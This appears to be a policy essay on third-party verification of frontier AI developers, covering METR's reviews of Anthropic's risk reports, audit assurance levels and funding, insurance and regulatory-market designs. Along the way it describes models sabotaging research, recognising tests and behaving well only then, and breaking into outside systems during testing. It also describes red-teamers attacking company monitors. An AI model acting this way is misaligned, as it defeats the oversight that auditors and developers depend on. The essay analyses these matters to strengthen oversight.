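At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level in the near term. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant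 deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. At AAL-1, the auditor might read a description of the monitor and the company's own figures on how much the monitor catches. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineers, read the logs and attack the monitor. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to know that the logs were complete and that no agents were running on undisclosed computers.

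Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors may need to see model internals, training processes and how the company uses its computing power, and developers need to show them without exposing secrets to thieves or rivals. One proposed solution is for an AI system to analyse material too sensitive to share and give the auditor only the result. The auditor would then need a reason to trust that system, especially if the audited company had built it.

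Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of checking, including METR and AIUC, so they have an interest in seeing more of it. But their low rating of current practice also covers their own work.

### METR's October review: is the risk from misalignment low?

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by quietly sabotaging research. The rating covers the company's models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2.

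Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Another is that if it had, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers could assign quite different probabilities to these terms. If they mean 1% and 60%, there is a 0.4% chance that such misalignment has gone unnoticed and that the safeguards would fail. If they mean 5% and 55%, the chance is about 2.3%, more than five times as high. An assessor could accept both claims without settling which estimate is right. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence on whether Claude is misaligned.

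In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible". But it suspected that the model had misbehaved in undetected ways similar to those already known, and it urged more study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their review of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and methodology but none of its conclusions.

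Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to the safeguards or to training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

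Testing could miss a higher risk. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 100,000, and testers watch it do 10,000 tasks (both figures are invented). They have a 9.5% chance of seeing any sabotage. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 1%. Over ten million real tasks, the same model would sabotage about 100. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment, along with hidden capabilities and possible sudden changes in a model's behaviour as it grows.

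A verdict based on what models cannot do also goes out of date quickly. METR published its view of the July models 97 days after the date that view applied to. By then, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### METR's November reviews: how much is AI speeding up research?

METR got much more access for its next assessment. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company whose models help build their successors could move faster than its safety work. The public version of its August report described the speed-up so far as significant but less than twofold.

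From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and the private version of the Risk Report, and interview researchers. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. On the AAL scale, METR's work was probably closer to AAL-2 than the October review was.

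Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An assessor who wanted to please a client could have chosen an assumption that gave a result near the bottom of that range and defended it honestly.

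The private report was also less reassuring than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" described that number accurately, but most readers would have imagined a smaller one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers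 go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. This is an improvement on a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, where a reader usually can't tell what the assessor saw but left out. But it doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis. A second expert who disagreed with METR would have to argue from the minority of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

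### The same claim in an ISO or SOC 2 audit

Suppose Anthropic had asked its existing kinds of assessor to check its claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would look at the process behind the claim. Anthropic's report describes a review done before staff start using a new model. The auditor could check who does this review, whether it happened for a sample of models and whether anyone followed up the problems it raised. The auditor would record a nonconformity if the company had skipped the review for a model in the sample, but not if everyone had followed the process and reached the wrong answer. The standard requires only that the company have a method for assessing whether severe misalignment in the model is "very unlikely".

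For a SOC 2 report, the company would first have to turn the claim into controls. It might state that software scans the work of its internal agents and that staff investigate each alert within a day. In a Type 2 report, the accountant would pick perhaps 25 alerts and check how quickly staff investigated each one. Suppose the software detects only 60 of every 100 attempts at sabotage. The accountant could still give a clean opinion if staff investigated all 25 alerts on time, because the 40 missed attempts produced no alerts to sample. The report would also cover misalignment only where it affected one of SOC 2's five subjects.

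| | Does the company follow its plan? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Yes, for the management processes in its scope, judged from samples | Shows whether someone is responsible for testing them | Shows only that the company assessed the risk |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Only for the controls the company lists | Shows whether those controls operated as described | No answer |
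| METR's October review | Not its main subject | A partial answer, from the company's own evidence | An expert opinion that the risk is low, with doubts about the evidence |

Even METR answered a narrower question than the one in the last column. It gave an opinion on the size of the risk but did not settle whether people outside the company should have to accept it.

Control audits can still be useful for AI. The contractor filters failed because somebody forgot to switch them on, and a thorough control audit with the right scope is a good way to find that kind of failure. METR's October team, which read a report in which Anthropic had already disclosed the problem, was less able than a control auditor to find other gaps like it.

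### Access as a substitute for the fee

METR is funded by donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to the August entry in its *Updates*. Its page on a fundraising site, *METR*, says it does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use, from the companies it assesses. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

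On the honesty condition, METR has no fee to lose by upsetting a developer. It could still lose access, which it needs to do this work. Donors presumably give partly because METR has that access, so a quarrel with several developers might eventually reduce its funding too.

METR has disclosed this pressure in its own report, which a payment card assessor in the same position would be unlikely to do. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced how it ran the exercise, including the option for companies to drop out quietly and its choice of which redactions to contest.

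Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it lacks real independence, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

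Gyges is clearly right about authority. Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, may request its own outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) appeared.

The record on independence is more mixed. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November METR thought a threshold might have been crossed without Anthropic declaring it. An assessor mainly trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either finding. Yet METR accepted the company's overall rating in March, October and November. An honest assessor would have accepted those ratings if they were right, but so would an assessor that criticised the details to look tough while avoiding the verdict Anthropic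 feared most. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to tell which kind of assessor METR was.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and would publish their own results. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic no longer has a veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

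Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators have similar access but less power, because Anthropic can ask them to leave, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also expects evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally, which is hard for a team that works on Anthropic's laptops.

### Few assessors and fast-changing models

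If all six companies in the Accord wanted teams the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 specialists at once, plus more to assess smaller developers and check the assessors. Few people have the skills, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that reviewers need expertise suited to the particular system. An AI agent built on a weaker model can outperform one built on a stronger model if the software around it is better, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge the agent.

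Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Large consulting firms can supply staff much faster than METR can, but they may have to learn how frontier models fail while assessing them. Brundage and colleagues worry that the field will grow quickly by lowering its standards. The Pentagon's suspended cybersecurity programme, by contrast, kept its entry rules and ran short of assessors.

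A small pool also means that the same people check several developers. METR has assessed agents at four rival developers, and in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. This experience helps METR compare companies. But if METR overlooks a kind of hidden misbehaviour at one company, it will probably overlook it at the others too, and four favourable reviews would then provide little more evidence than one.

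Developers have a fair reason to give only a few people access, since every assessor is another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor with employee-level access at several developers would be a much more attractive target.

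Frequent changes to AI products make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. For example, a finding about Anthropic's agents might expire when the company gives them access to a new system. Assessors could thoroughly review slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, while automated checks monitored the product continuously.

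METR prefers regular assessments of the whole company to checks just before each model's release, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all, as with Anthropic's Model 2. But regular assessments work less well when models improve quickly. If a company's models improve twice as fast as they used to, a yearly assessment covers as much change as one every two years did before.

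### What incomplete checks have found

The best evidence that partial checks are worth having comes from a mistake that Anthropic caught because it had to prepare evidence for METR. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model might have had internet access, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

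METR's criticism can also change what a company publishes. After its May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report, and it released an updated review to match. When METR attacked the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, it found weaknesses that the companies hadn't known about and could then repair.

Gyges would reply that a weak check can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one, and suspects that putting METR inside Anthropic could keep real regulators out. The risk is serious if politicians start to treat METR's reviews as official approval, but smaller while METR publishes its doubts next to its conclusions, as it did in October.

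In each of the successes above, the developer cooperated. METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on drafts, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews, nearly all of which came from Anthropic. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic's staff reported the missing transcripts when they found them. A developer with something to hide could have left them out with little chance of METR noticing.

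## Which changes would make paid verification of AI more trustworthy?

METR takes no fees from developers, but it depends on donations and on developers granting it inside access. Donations are unlikely to fund such a team at every frontier developer, so most reformers accept that developers will cover the cost, directly or indirectly. They propose to change who hires the assessor, who inspects the assessor's work, or who pays when a checked system fails. They want to make the honesty condition, pV ≥ g, easier to meet by lowering g (the gain from pleasing the client) or raising p (the chance that a false pass comes to light) or V (the future profit the assessor would lose if exposed).

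### Paying from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so one that spends $40 billion would owe $20 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set entry requirements and move each assessor to a different developer after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

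Suppose a yearly audit of one developer costs $2 million, of which $400,000 is the assessor's profit (all figures here are invented). If the developer hires the assessor directly, and the assessor can expect to keep the work for another five years by giving a pass, failing the developer would lose it $2 million in profit. If exposure of a false pass would cost the assessor $10 million, the probability of exposure, p, must be at least 20% to keep the assessor strict.

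Now suppose the developer pays the same $2 million into a fund that covers six developers and chooses assessors by lot from a pool of five. An assessor that fails one developer has the same chances in the next draw, so it loses no audit fees. It may still hope to sell the developer other services, and if those would bring in $100,000 of profit, p must be at least 1%. If the fund bans such contracts, the assessor has no financial reason to please the developer.

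But a badly run fund could be worse than direct payment. Each of the five assessors can expect a fifth of the profit on six audits, or $480,000 a year. If the developers control the fund and can have a strict assessor removed from its list, one unwelcome report could cost that assessor five years of profit, or $2.4 million.

| Arrangement | Profit lost by failing the developer | Chance of exposure needed to keep the assessor strict |
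|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $2 million | 20% |
| Fund draws lots, side contracts allowed | $100,000 | 1% |
| Fund draws lots and bans side contracts | None | None |
| Fund draws lots, but developers can remove assessors | $2.4 million | 24% |

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would then take over. A levy fixed by law would remove the risk that companies stop contributing, which they can do if contributions are voluntary.

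A fund also does not stop assessors from doing too little work. An assessor paid $2 million whatever it finds could do $600,000 of work instead of $1.6 million and keep the difference. With $10 million at stake, p would have to be at least 10% to deter this. The fund could reach 10% by repeating one audit in five, the share of pollution readings that engineering colleges repeated in Gujarat. Repeats would add about $400,000 to the average cost of an audit.

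The main practical objection is that a lottery could choose an unsuitable firm. A firm that specialises in biological weapons may be little use for checking defences against hackers, and developers have good reason to admit as few firms as possible. The fund could first select the firms with the right skills and security, then draw lots among them. But this only works if at least two firms qualify, and some specialisms may have only one today.

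In an appendix on alternatives to having the client pay, Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, and business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any arrangement because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Business customers look like the weakest candidates because a hospital, for example, might pay for tests of the product it uses but has little reason to pay for checks on a model the developer has not released.

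They also explain why ordinary independence rules fit frontier AI badly. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees is considered a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House Accord, and earned the same fees from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. The Accord's companies have instead promised to hire their own auditors by then.

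### An auditor of auditors

Somebody has to check the quality of assessors' work, however the assessors are chosen. Brundage and colleagues want legislators to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The new body would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries to help it compete with developers for staff.

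Among other inspection methods, they suggest giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit. This raises p without waiting for a disaster, and the power to withdraw accreditation raises V. If the body repeats one audit in ten, and a repeat exposes a false pass eight times out of ten, p is 8%. An assessor that would lose $2 million by failing its client then needs $25 million at stake to stay strict, which few specialist firms have. If a fund cuts the assessor's possible loss to $100,000, $1.25 million is enough. Inspection and pooled payment therefore work much better together than either does alone.

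A second auditor will repeat the first one's mistake if the developer hides the same evidence from both. Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers, so that staff who know about a serious omission have a reason to report it. They also suggest tracking how a company uses all of its computing power, which would make it harder to run an undisclosed model.

The inspectors could be captured too, and the PCAOB's recent history shows how much depends on whoever appoints the board and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove board members, that funding come from several sources, and that many of the seats go to people from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments would be harder to capture than one, but the United States seems unlikely to give foreign officials a say over who may audit its leading AI companies.

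A body like this needs legislation, so they also propose public reports that could start immediately. Developers, donors, investors and insurers would pay for the reports, which would come out at least every quarter and cover how much auditing is going on and how good it is. One measure would be how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, adds that bodies overseeing assessors should keep public registers, hear complaints and publish disciplinary decisions. Publication matters because a reprimand does little harm to an assessor if customers don't hear about it.

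### Britain's choice: certify the people

The UK government put certifying individual professionals first in its 2025 roadmap because it thought the market was too young to gain much from accrediting firms or certifying their methods.

Certifying a method, such as a particular way of testing for bias, could make services more consistent and help British firms sell abroad. However, certification under a comparable scheme for security products took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate could lead people to think experts agree on a method when they don't.

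Certifying or registering individuals would let a firm show that its staff had the right skills, and give people a recognisable way into the work. But the government judged it too early to create a regulated profession. It asked a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. It also promised £11 million for new testing methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

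The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on the code, the skills framework and the map was under way a year after the roadmap. Professional certification is meant to follow.

A qualification that a professional body can withdraw gives each auditor something personal to lose, even when the firm would gain from pleasing the client. A voluntary code adds little to V unless somebody enforces it. The consortium may find enforcement awkward, because BCS describes its tasks as including "building the credibility and status" of AI assurance services. The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI, so some of the companies being assessed will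 have a say in how assessors should behave.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should issue certificates. The paper concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet". This seems right for frontier AI, because an auditor who depends on the client has the same reason to be lenient whether or not they are well qualified.

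### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs) are a version of what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. In their proposal, each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but can switch to another, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, turned a version of the idea into model legislation.

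The danger is that independent verification organizations (IVOs) will compete by being lenient. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes this as a key design flaw, because under most IVO proposals the developer selects and pays its IVO.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by a private regulator licensed by the government. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the regulator ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose this protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, since it could lose its own protection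 because of another client's accident.

Suppose the protection is worth $100 million to a developer and a lenient regulator would save it $5 million in safety work (both figures are invented). If the lenient regulator's chance of losing its licence is more than five percentage points higher than a stricter regulator's, choosing it would, on average, cost the developer more than it saves. In effect, Ball's proposal gives the client a stake in the assessor's honesty, which none of the other proposals for private assessors does.

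Ball calls revoking a regulator's licence a blunt instrument and expects governments to do it only for serious misconduct. Revocation would matter most, and be hardest to carry out, when the regulator had certified many of the largest developers. If it had certified four of the six largest, for example, losing its licence would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well. Officials would be under great pressure to find another solution, and developers might expect that sharing a regulator would protect them.

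Supporters also argue that measuring results leaves less room for leniency. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares independent verification to a crash test of the product. But car makers cannot choose among laboratories that each design their own crash test. IVOs that design their own tests give developers that choice, unless the government defines the result precisely. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have had a federal AI centre set the safety outcomes, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. OpenAI proposed that the centre set only the audit method. Fathom prefers setting outcomes and leaves open whether there should be many IVOs or just one.

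There may not be many independent verifiers for some time. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, participants in a February 2026 workshop said that demand for independent checks was still too weak and that venture capital was reluctant to invest.

#### How to reward a private regulator

A government could also pay private regulators for good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out which kind of payment would make them diligent. Its model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the payments.

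Each regulator moves first. It can invest in good tests, which reduce its profit by 1 and catch unsafe development 60% of the time, or it can skip them and catch nobody. The companies see its choice and then race in pairs for a prize worth 100. In the paper's main example, a company that neglects safety works 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Safety work costs a company 1. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

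When nobody is checking and a rival neglects safety, a company that stays safe loses the race and ends up with −1, while one that copies the rival earns 30 on average (leaving out a small income from ordinary sales). If both stayed safe, each would earn 49. With good tests, a company facing an unsafe rival earns 39 by staying safe and at most about 25 by copying it. Good tests can therefore make the whole market safer, but no regulator will buy them at its own expense.

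Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With either payment set at 1.2, a regulator's profit depends on how the companies behave:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
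|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because companies learn to adjust to the regulator they face. When a regulator buys good tests, these companies start to behave, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty, however large. With the vigilant payment, that regulator keeps its money because the companies are safe, while a careless regulator has to give it back.

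Bova and colleagues then simulated what happens when regulators and companies gradually copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in tests and companies kept taking risks. With vigilant payments, many but not all regulators bought good tests. Once companies are routinely safe, a regulator earns 1.2 without tests and only 0.2 with good ones (first row of the table), so regulators grow careless until companies notice.

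In the same model, a government that ran the tests itself, equally well, reduced risk further because it never grew careless. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market because their government also slows companies down when society would gain more from speed, whereas private regulators stop testing when it no longer pays. But over-regulation matters much less in the model when a disaster would greatly harm outsiders. That weakens the argument for the market in frontier AI, where fear of such harm is the main reason for having checks.

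The vigilant payment also depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed. In the model, it always does. If it discovers some of the missed violations, the payment must exceed 1 divided by the share it discovers. This is the honesty condition, with the payment as V and the money saved on tests as g. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government discovers more than 83% of the missed violations. If it discovers 10%, the payment must be above 10. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need enough expertise to monitor AI companies independently, but regulatory markets are supposed to make up for a lack of that expertise.

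The model also assigns companies to regulators, so they cannot shop for a lenient one. Its finding about payment still applies to real legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence if the models it verified prove too risky, which works like a vigilant payment with the licence in place of the money.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors. The insurer would have to assess the risk before setting a price, and would lose money if it underestimated that risk.

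Having the insurer do the assessment changes the honesty condition more than the other proposals do. An ordinary assessor suffers only if someone shows that it gave a false pass. An insurer must pay a valid claim whether it was lenient, careless or merely unlucky, so nobody has to prove that it was at fault. The organisation making the judgement also bears the financial risk, which is not the case in AIUC's arrangement.

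An insurer with many customers may also support safety work that benefits all of them. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner doesn't benefit from that protection and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit, because it pays fewer claims when fires don't spread.

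The developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers can compete by asking fewer questions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether promised safeguards exist, and that cyber insurance matured over about 20 years without solving this problem. A law could require developers to give insurers access, but insurers would then need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

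#### Losses too large or too rare to price

Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, and that the insurance policy pays at most $1 billion (all figures are invented). The expected loss to society is $10 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $100,000. The insurer would not spend $1 million a year on tests that eliminated the risk, even though they would save society an expected $10 million a year. The insurer also cannot know that the chance is 1 in 10,000. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fair annual price for this cover could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million.

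An insurer also covers only what its customer is legally liable for. According to Noema, AI developers are currently liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, and the victim has to prove it. Few precautions are well established in frontier AI, so the insurer might owe nothing after a major accident. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clearer liability laws as well.

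But insurers may refuse to sell cover if the law makes liability too broad or unpredictable. Ball recalls that in the 1980s American vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments struggled to afford insurance, or could not get it at all. Several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. If cover is compulsory and nobody will sell it, developers have to stop work or the government has to insure them.

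AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as a way to raise more money. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a regular return, but if a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of their money would go towards the losses. The price investors demanded would also give the public an estimate of the risk, although investors know even less about a developer's safeguards than an insurer does.

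Another option is to make each frontier developer partly liable for catastrophes its rivals cause. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor each other, and that they might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. Rival developers are among the few organisations with the skill to judge each other's safeguards, but they might use the inspections to learn each other's secrets, or agree on modest standards that suited all of them. A mutual insurer with six members also could not cover a loss large enough to ruin all six.

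Brundage and colleagues see a narrower role for insurance. They think it best suits the everyday risks of using AI products and least suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. For the everyday risks, insurers could choose and pay the firm that checks a customer, giving assessors a source of payment they lack. Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would, in turn, make an insurance market possible. On either view, insurers would work with assessors instead of replacing them.

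### Government assessors for the most sensitive tests

Insurers are least able to price the largest risks, and some tests for those risks require access that a developer may not want to give any private firm. In a "black-box" test, the evaluator sends requests to a model and reads the answers. A "white-box" test also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, which would be very valuable to a thief.

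*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine inspection and audit regimes, mainly American, in industries such as aviation, finance, telecommunications and medical software. Public bodies had a larger role where the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, they are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of public bodies.

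Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could do black-box tests and check governance and security, under public supervision. The study shows where governments have chosen to do the checking themselves, but it did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so it does not prove that governments do it better.

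A government assessor has no client to lose, so the fee adds nothing to g. But it can face political pressure, particularly from a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race. An agency that relies on developers' goodwill for access is in much the same position as METR, so Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee access.

Ball argues that a central regulator could not adapt fast enough and would be open to political interference. Limiting the regulator to the most sensitive tests answers part of this objection, because private firms would remain free to experiment with the rest. Staffing is a harder problem. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time at specialist organisations that test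 frontier AI for safety. More than 100 of them were technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had £66 million a year.

Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public assessors partly through industry fees, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB. But a public body that does its most important tests in secret is hard to check. If it wrongly cleared a model, private evaluators with black-box access might never find the fault. A second public team, perhaps from an allied country, would therefore have to repeat some of the tests.
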